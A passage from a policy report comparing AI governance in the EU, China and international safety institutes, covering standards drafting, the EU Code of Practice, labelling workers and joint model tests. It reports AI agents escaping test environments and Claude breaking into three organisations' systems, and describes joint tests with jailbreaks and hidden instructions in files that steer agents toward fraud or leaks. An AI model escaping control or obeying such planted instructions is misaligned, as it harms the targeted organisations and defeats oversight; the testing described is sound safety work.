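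In February 2026 the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor and said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without drafting or voting. It rejected the demand for openness, arguing that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing the draft or the minutes, and that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It added that strict conflict-of-interest rules, like those for its own expert groups, would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs.

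The need for expertise is a fair reason not to ban company engineers from the committee, but it doesn't justify withholding their employers' names. The argument about legal effect is awkward because the Commission says outsiders have no right to know who is writing a standard while it is still a draft, which is when they can most easily influence it.

Anjinho wrote in a letter of 30 April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that important issues remained, and she asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards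 bodies accountable and reviews their standards before approving them. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, but these suggestions are not binding. Her office has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies.

### A small group for six late drafts

While the inquiry was under way, JTC 21 was behind schedule on the standards, which the Commission had wanted in 2025. In October of that year the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Under the plan in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the working groups receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry goes well, the national bodies skip the formal vote, and any comments from the enquiry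 are held for the next version of the standard.

This shortcut disadvantages the organisations without a vote most. A trade union expert influences a standard mainly by arguing in a working group for changes to its wording, and the plan moves much of that argument into a smaller group that may not include the expert. Companies might also use a flawed version for years even if someone spots the flaw during the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC answer that they consulted the four organisations, that the enquiry stays open to everyone, and that the measure is exceptional and temporary.

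The case for hurrying has weakened since then. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that in late 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them until standards and other support were ready. Under that proposal, a slow committee could have postponed the law. Lawmakers instead set fixed dates in an amendment adopted in July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives these as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. The earlier date is 16 months after the deadline that applied when the boards cut the procedure short.

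### How experts wrote the code

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code of Practice. The code did not go through a standards body or a national vote. The chairs and vice-chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The participants included academics, civil society groups and companies that build products on other firms' models.

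Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that other participants were absent from these, and predicted in January 2025 that the providers would do most of the work. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* credits the independent experts with preparing the text. The chairs did write it, but the providers could raise their objections with them in person. This access is useful because the providers know what a test costs and whether it is feasible, but they are also the companies that the code is meant to restrain.

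### How the list of risks changed

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July, about ten weeks after the original deadline.

One safety provision is fairly easy to trace through the drafts: the list of risks that every developer of a frontier model must assess. The first draft listed six:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
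- loss of control over the model;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that developers only had to consider. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each developer decides for itself whether it has found one.

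Civil society groups wanted discrimination to stay on the compulsory list. The argument for moving it is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, whereas much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition includes fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk may harm.

The final list is close to what the large developers already tested for under their own safety frameworks, so it suited them, but that doesn't prove they asked for the change. Providers made part of their case in workshops that the other participants didn't attend, which makes it hard to trace an edit to a particular company.

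### What the safety chapter asks for

The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A developer that signs the code must write a safety framework, send it to the AI Office and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. The developer sets that level itself, as it does under SB 53, but under the code the AI Office receives the reasoning and can challenge it.

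Signatories must also state who inside the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The four layers of the White House accord, written more than a year after the code, follow a similar pattern.

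The code has stricter rules on outside testing than the accord. Before release, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it started looking for evaluators early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

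After release, the developer must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not take legal action against them over what they find and publish, as long as they follow its rules on disclosing weaknesses.

The developer still picks the evaluators, and it has to publish summaries of its own risk reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. It must, however, give the AI Office any reports the evaluators have written, as far as confidentiality allows. This lets a body with legal powers read findings that the public may never see, which is closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than a report to the developer's own board. But the AI Office will learn little if the contract lets the developer keep the important parts of a report confidential.

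### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller firms to which the safety chapter doesn't apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). Fourteen months later, its chief executive drafted an American accord with no penalties. Nvidia signed that accord but is not on the European list of signatories, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

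Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt a company from the Act, and UGGC Avocats, a law firm, expects the Commission to check non-signatories more strictly. For signatories, the Commission will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. UGGC Avocats also writes that signing brings a presumption of compliance, but the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards.

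The signatories now help to settle what the code means through a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Most of them have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office restricted the use of "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer accept a danger on the grounds that other companies' models already create it. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that developers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. OpenAI's right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system looks like such a clause. The code's wording has not changed, but a developer that relies on a rival's behaviour now has more to prove. The AI Office published a report of the meeting in August.

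### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to provide access, including to the source code if necessary. America's CAISI and private evaluators need the developer's agreement to get access.

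Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €10 billion could owe €300 million, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

The first big case will probably concern the agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) adds that the Commission had sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November. Officials were still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*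 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models inside its research environment. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that come from developing them. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have little power over a dangerous model until its developer puts it on the market. The exemption would be much harder to invoke for a test on a model that customers were already using.

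A contractor's involvement further complicates Anthropic's case. KultureGeek reports that a faulty set-up at Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for Anthropic, gave Claude real internet access during what should have been a simulation. Claude then broke into the systems of three organisations. Article 55 places its duties on the model's provider, so Anthropic would pay any fine the Commission imposed for a breach, even if Irregular made the mistake.

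## China's national standards and its labelling workforce

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, oversees the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards. The regulator is therefore involved from the start, whereas in the EU private standards bodies draft the technical detail of the AI rules and the Commission reviews it afterwards. One of the Chinese standards covers labelling, including who may do it, who must check it and when a whole batch must be thrown away.

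### Who writes the rules

The binding rules are the Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025). The provider must register its model with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. Among other things, it has to show that the model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. Neither California nor the EU makes a frontier developer pass a government review before release.

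The committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), turns these broad duties into tests. Its main text on generative AI is *Cybersecurity Technology*, a services standard usually known by its number, GB/T 45654. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so companies are not legally required to follow it. But according to its introduction, it supports registration, testing and evaluation, and a company that ignored it would probably have a harder time persuading the regulator that its model was safe.

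The services standard lists 41 drafting organisations. Twenty-three are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Six are state bodies, one of them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the other twelve are universities, laboratories and research institutes. The companies' 56 per cent share is almost exactly what Corporate Europe Observatory found for companies and consultancies on the EU's committee.

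The standard's preface contains the Chinese list and the names of the individual drafters, which anyone can read, whereas the European campaigners had to search LinkedIn. The list doesn't show who argued for what. It includes no trade union, consumer group or foreign company, while Europe's working groups do admit unions and consumer groups.

### What a model has to pass

The services standard lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, nine kinds of discrimination, and breaches of copyright and privacy. Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update it every month. At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of these risks.

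Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should not refuse, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A developer therefore can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

The rules also cover training data. Before collecting from a website or other source, the provider must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

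The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University group that translated the text, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese developers face "cutthroat competition" and release models quickly. Zhang and colleagues point to a different weakness, that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. The 31 risks include promoting terrorism but don't specifically mention help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A 10 per cent failure rate might be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen.

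### The annotation standard

On the same day in April 2025, the two agencies issued a companion standard on labelling, GB/T 45674-2025, titled *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification*. It is also a recommended standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. ChineseStandard.net, which sells translations, still listed it as valid in March 2026.

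Before labellers start work, the company that wants the data or the organisation that runs the labelling must train them in the task rules, the software, data security and typical safety risks. They then sit an exam, which also covers the relevant laws, and only those who pass may label. The organiser must retrain and re-examine them periodically and after any major rule change, and suspend or disqualify anyone who fails.

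The standard divides the work into four roles:

- executors, who write, rank or tag the data;
- reviewers, who check the results;
- arbitrators, who decide when executors disagree;
- supervisors, who spot-check everyone's work and look out for leaks and other security problems.

On any one task, the executor and the reviewer should be different people.

The standard sets different checks for functional and safety labels. Functional labels teach a model to perform a task, such as describing Beijing to a tourist. An inspector samples each batch, sends inaccurate work back and discards the batch if it contains illegal or harmful content. Safety labels teach a model to respond safely. In one of the standard's examples, a user asks how to download pirated software. The good answer refuses, cites copyright law and suggests legal alternatives, and the bad one points out how much money piracy saves.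 A reviewer has to approve every safety label, and the organiser must discard any batch in which more than 5 per cent fail.

In a batch of 10,000 safety labels, 501 failures would therefore void the other 9,499. The standard doesn't specify who bears that loss. A labelling firm that pays per accepted item could pass the loss on to its labellers, including those who made no mistakes.

The standard does not cover pay, working hours, breaks, employment contracts or psychological support, even though safety labelling can involve violent and pornographic material. It gives disqualified labellers no way to appeal, and its arbitrators settle only disputes about labels. It does require the organiser to log every correction with the identities of the original labeller and the corrector, both versions and both times, so a manager can trace any error to a person.

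The committee's remit partly explains these omissions. The drafters set out to prevent data theft, leaks, deliberate data corruption and unsafe output, and other Chinese laws deal with wages and hours. But exhausted labellers make more mistakes, so there would be grounds to limit a labeller's daily quota even in a standard that covered only data quality.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

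The agencies had published a stricter draft for comment in April 2024, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The draft recommended that safety labels make up at least 30 per cent of the labels used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's answers. The final text recommends 3 per cent of all labels. For a dataset of a million labels, this cuts the recommended number from 300,000 to 30,000. The final text adds a recommended minimum of 200 safety labels for each of the 31 listed risks, but that comes to only 6,200.

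The draft also barred anyone from holding more than one role in the same task and stated a preference for Chinese-made labelling platforms. The final version requires only that executors and reviewers be different people, and it drops the preference.

All three changes make labelling cheaper or easier to organise. The draft named three drafting organisations, all state bodies or state-backed laboratories, while the final annotation standard names 41, of which 28 are companies. Companies may well have persuaded the committee to drop expensive requirements. Or the 30 per cent figure may never have been workable, since a model trained so heavily on safety examples might refuse too many requests. The published texts include no reasons for the changes. None of the 41 drafting organisations represents labellers.

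### Voluntary rules for frontier risks

Chinese officials take catastrophic risks seriously but have addressed them mostly in non-binding documents. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. It covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new binding law.

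In December 2024, 17 companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming. An update in July 2025 added a pledge to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. As with the White House accord, outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of whether they keep their commitments.

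The most detailed Chinese framework for frontier risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They published it in July 2025 for developers to adopt. Under the framework, a model that crosses an early-warning "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and more oversight. A "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome, and crossing it can stop further development or release.

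Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests models against the framework and publishes the results. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and deception, and found that no tested model had crossed a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in a report of the same title in February 2026. Publication lets other researchers challenge the methods, which they can't do with DeepSeek's unpublished tests. However, the laboratory cannot order a developer to act on a bad result.

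In November 2026 Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion framework for open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. The framework starts from the fact that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can check who its customers are, filter their requests and suspend abusers. A developer loses all three controls once people have downloaded the weights, and a skilled user can often remove the safety training with a small amount of further training.

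They conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that developers should test what an attacker could make of it after removing the safeguards. Models then fall into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Releases the weights in full, with basic documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Restricts or staggers the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first |
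| Red | Suspends or postpones the release |

Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the worked example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access and offered it through its servers, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is evidence that a commercial developer can delay an open release, but weaker evidence that the framework would stop one, because Z.AI co-wrote the rules, decided that its model had met them and eventually published the weights.

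The framework also sets no numerical thresholds for its zones, relying instead on an overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely users and setting, and society's capacity to absorb the harm. It lets developers test a model more lightly if it is well below the closed-source frontier, on the grounds that it adds little to what people can already get. The EU's AI Office restricted similar "marginal risk" arguments in July 2026. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk.

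China therefore requires a check before release that focuses on what a model says, while checks on whether it could help cause a catastrophe are voluntary. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require evaluations for catastrophic risk as well, and to make every frontier developer maintain a safety framework. This would be easier in China than in the United States because China's registration system already requires developers of public-facing services to undergo an assessment.

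### Where the labelling is done

The Chinese government treats data labelling as an industry to develop. In 2024 the National Data Administration designated seven cities as labelling bases: Baoding, Changsha, Chengdu, Datong, Hefei, Shenyang and Haikou. That December it issued a policy to promote the industry, with a target of more than 20 per cent average annual growth until 2027. *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), an industry report by the government-affiliated research institute CAICT and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, presents labelling as a small entry point for serving national strategy.

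Apart from Haikou, the bases are inland, where wages and rents are generally lower than in Beijing or Shanghai. Labelling firms also use contractors and vocational students. The students are in a particularly weak position to complain about a quota or a rejected batch, because their schools often require an internship for graduation and Chinese labour law doesn't generally treat interns as employees. The annotation standard doesn't distinguish between interns and permanent staff, and both would sit the same exam.

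### Kenyan labellers in WhatsApp groups

Some Chinese companies also buy labelling abroad. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025), an investigation for the news site Rest of World, describes a man called Ken working in Nairobi at three in the morning. He watches short clips, such as waves on a beach and a woman in a yoga pose, and tries to decide whether each is in slow motion.

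The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* summarises their findings. Middlemen recruit workers, many of them students, through Google Forms, organise them in WhatsApp groups and pay them through M-Pesa, a mobile money service. Shifts last up to 12 hours, and some workers earn as little as 700 Kenyan shillings ($5.42) a day. During a trial phase, applicants have to classify up to 20,000 clips a day with 90 per cent accuracy, and the whole team can lose the work if they miss the target. After the trial, the load rises to 26,000 clips per person per day. Performance rankings appear in the WhatsApp groups every day.

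A worker who classified 26,000 clips in a 12-hour shift without breaks would have about 1.7 seconds for each. Ken had watched each of his clips several times. At 700 shillings for the day, the worker would earn about 45 US cents an hour, or one cent for every 48 clips. These are the harshest figures in the reporting, and not every worker will have faced all of them at once. But even at half that quota, a worker would have little time to watch a clip twice.

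The workers told Rest of World that they had no formal contracts or benefits and often didn't know which company they were working for. Their accounts are good evidence of how the groups operate, but less useful for identifying the buyers, because the workers dealt only with middlemen.

A worker who wants to recover unpaid wages has to name an employer, prove what it promised and find an authority that can make it pay. The WhatsApp arrangement makes all three difficult. The M-Pesa record shows who sent the money, but the sender may be a middleman with few assets who can delete the group and start another. If the worker saved the messages, they might help prove the quota and the rate. Even if a court in Nairobi accepted the claim, it would have trouble enforcing a judgment against an unidentified company in China. The Decoder reports that Kenya's current labour laws give these workers no safety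 net, although the government is working on new rules.

American companies have usually hired Kenyan labellers through established outsourcing firms, such as Sama. Workers can identify these firms and have taken them to court, though that doesn't guarantee a remedy. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, told Rest of World that the Chinese supply chains make accountability nearly impossible.

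The annotation standard offers these workers little help. If the clips are used to train a generative model, the standard calls for the buyer to have exam records, secure devices and a log of corrections, which a network of WhatsApp groups probably doesn't provide. But the standard is only recommended, and it gives labellers no right to complain if a buyer ignores it.

Joan Kinyua, a former data labeller, founded the Data Labelers Association with other workers in Nairobi in February 2025, and it now represents about 1,100 people in Kenya. She had lost her own work in late 2023 when a platform suspended her account without warning and answered her appeal with automated messages, according to El Periódico's *Joan Kinyua, antigua anotadora de datos* (2026). The association can collect evidence and speak for people who are afraid of losing their place in a WhatsApp group, but it can't bargain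 with a company its members can't name. The Kenyan government is the most obvious remaining place to turn, but in July 2026 Kinyua said the association had not yet had a "meaningful" meeting with the authorities.

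## Joint testing by government AI safety institutes

Kenyans test AI models and also label data for them. Kenya's AI safety institute is the only African member of an international network that began work in November 2024. The other nine members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members compare how they test advanced models and try to agree on common methods. The network has no power over developers, and it has used its joint tests to improve testing methods rather than to decide whether a particular model is fit for release.

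In December 2025, after a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The trade press noted that the new name omits "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The new name describes the joint tests fairly well, since they mostly concern measurement.

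Members have since agreed that evaluators should consider how models perform in different languages and cultures, one of several points of consensus listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. What evaluators should prioritise is still an open question. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) later announced a fuller best-practice document.

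The network has published three joint tests, and the members divided the work differently each time.

| Work | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the test | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and leaks); UK (cybersecurity) |
| New tasks or tests from other members | None recorded | France (cybersecurity) | France and Kenya (fraud and leaks) |
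| Running the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia; UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore, France, South Korea; UK, EU, Australia (cybersecurity) |
| Translating | None recorded | Members, mostly for their own languages | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Labelling the outputs | None recorded | Members, one to three languages each | Members, one to three languages each |
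| Leading the analysis | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore; UK (cybersecurity) |

### The November 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. These covered school mathematics, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and performance in 14 languages. The other members gave input.

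The most useful result was how much the testers disagreed. On the mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9 per cent accuracy and the United States 96.4 per cent. The teams compared their code and logs, and found they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

The institutes' scores on the reading test still differed. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in America's. The American team had spent longer refining its instructions to the model. Whoever makes such choices can therefore move a score by nine points without changing the model or the questions.

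The American institute ran the language benchmark alone. Llama did best in English and much worse in low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, for which developers have little training text. But the institute had supplied examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for questions in every language, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The members concluded that native speakers could help make later tests more balanced.

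### Ten languages in February 2025

Singapore and Japan led the next test, in which two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, received the same 699 prompts in up to ten languages. The prompts came from three existing datasets, one of them Japanese and another from Meta. They covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

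Members translated more than 6,000 prompts or checked machine translations of them. Singapore then ran the tests in every language on Moonshot, its testing platform. A third model, called the judge, marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes labelled the same answers using Singapore's guide, and their labels were used wherever they differed from the judge's.

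Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that labellers accepted, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. Jailbreaking was the weakest category overall, and Japan's team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English.

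The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the sample would need. The judge accepted this answer, but the human labeller rejected it because it seemed to endorse the test.

Translation also raised legal problems. Canada's labellers, who worked on Cantonese, found a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer described a violation there, and even a perfect translation of it could test the wrong thing.

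Britain led a separate cybersecurity test of Mistral Large. The test used 40 hacking tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark, and 13,000 prompts that France supplied. Japan and South Korea translated material for the test, and several members analysed the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

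### Agents in July 2025

By July the institutes had moved on to testing agents. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether two anonymous models, one closed and one open-weight, would commit fraud or leak sensitive information when they had tools such as email and file access. The tools were simulated, so the models could not move real money or data.

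Each model attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. In some tasks, the user openly asked for help with a crime. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data elsewhere. In a third group, the request was harmless but easy to carry out carelessly, for example because two contacts had the same name.

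The closed model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the open-weight model about 23 per cent. To pass, an agent had to refuse a criminal task or complete a harmless one safely, so the failures include incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. Agents failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English because they couldn't carry them out. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and warned against reading much into small differences.

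Singapore led this work, but more members had a substantial role than in February. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, France and Kenya contributed new tasks and tools, and France and South Korea ran their own variations.

In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench and an easier benchmark, Intercode. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also says the AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than the prompts or tools did, and doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), barely helped. One model did worse when the testers made its output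 more random, though the British summary and the full report name different models.

### Who designs a test and who can run it

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) studies how much control evaluators have over their own work, using the three joint tests and twelve African projects. It distinguishes design authority from infrastructure authority.

They also divide design authority into two levels. An institute with framework authority decides what counts as harm, which measures to use and how to score the results. An institute with content authority contributes tasks, data or languages to a framework that someone else set. Kenya had content authority in July, since it wrote tasks but did not set the scoring.

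An evaluator also needs to know how long its access to models and computers will last, and whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent only if the evaluator can choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and keep going without anyone's approval. The two kinds of authority combine into four configurations:

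| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Kenya in February and July 2025 |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or none is used | AfroBench, which tests models in 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that tests speech recognition |
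| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in July 2025 |

The researchers found the African projects by searching academic databases, reports and code repositories. They examined 47 candidates in detail and kept twelve, two of which were Kenya's parts in the joint tests. Three people coded each project separately and then settled their disagreements. They classified four projects as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

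Kenyan staff were named as co-authors on the joint tests, so "extractive" is a harsh word for that work. The word better fits a Spanish study of fetal ultrasound, in which hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans but researchers in Spain designed the study and did the analysis. The researchers used a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware does not explain why the African hospitals were left out of the analysis.

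Most of the projects that ran models depended on short-term support. AfroBench used credits from Google and OpenAI, and IrokoBench, a similar project, had support from five sources. None of the access programmes renews automatically, so a team may have to apply again to test next year's models.

Only two projects reached high independence. Sunbird AI paid for about 20 hours of computing time with a Hewlett Foundation grant. The other, SAfriSenti, a South African project that studied the sentiment of tweets, used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteer labellers. Both worked with models they could run themselves, which a group testing a closed frontier model can't do even if it buys more computers.

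### Kenya and Canada

Adan and colleagues also coded what each of the ten members did in each of the three joint tests. This gave 29 records rather than 30, because the United States did not take part in July. The pilot's published report omits the institute's role for seven of these, so the argument is based on the other 22.

Kenya's role grew quickly. In February its staff labelled the models' Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili chapter. The judge had made some basic mistakes, such as missing a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). The labellers also found that one model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

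In July Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, about 6 per cent of the tasks in each language. It also translated the tests into Kiswahili, labelled the results and helped analyse the hacking transcripts. The Kenyan team found that the closed model sometimes shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and the tests used Singapore's scoring framework. Neither report mentions Kenya running a model. Of the four members that contributed to the design in July without leading, Kenya was the only one that didn't run any tests. Network directors met in Vancouver that month. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists representatives from the other nine members but none from Kenya, and doesn't explain why.

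The Kenyan institute knows how to write tasks that test whether a new model would help someone impersonate a mobile money service. To run them, it would need computers, access to the model and money for both. According to Adan and colleagues, the institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power.

A country's wealth doesn't fully determine its role in the joint tests. Kenya is the network's only lower-income member, but Canada had a very similar role. Canadian staff translated and labelled Cantonese and Farsi in February and Farsi in July, wrote the chapters on those languages and studied hacking transcripts. As with Kenya, the reports mention no Canadian model runs, though Canada could presumably have paid for some.

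This comparison is limited because nine of the ten members are rich, and every institute that led a test came from a rich country. With only one lower-income member, nobody can separate the effect of national wealth from the effects of staff numbers, experience or choice. Adan and colleagues estimate that the July report had four Kenyan authors, nine Canadian and fourteen Australian. Australia also had help from outside its government, including from two universities or research bodies and a private security firm.

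### Why poor scoring in Kiswahili matters

Human labellers are slow and expensive, so evaluators would like to leave most of the scoring to judge models. The two judge models in the July test disagreed with human labellers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time on average, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The disagreement rates in Kiswahili were 37.7 and 41.6 per cent, according to the Kenyan chapter.

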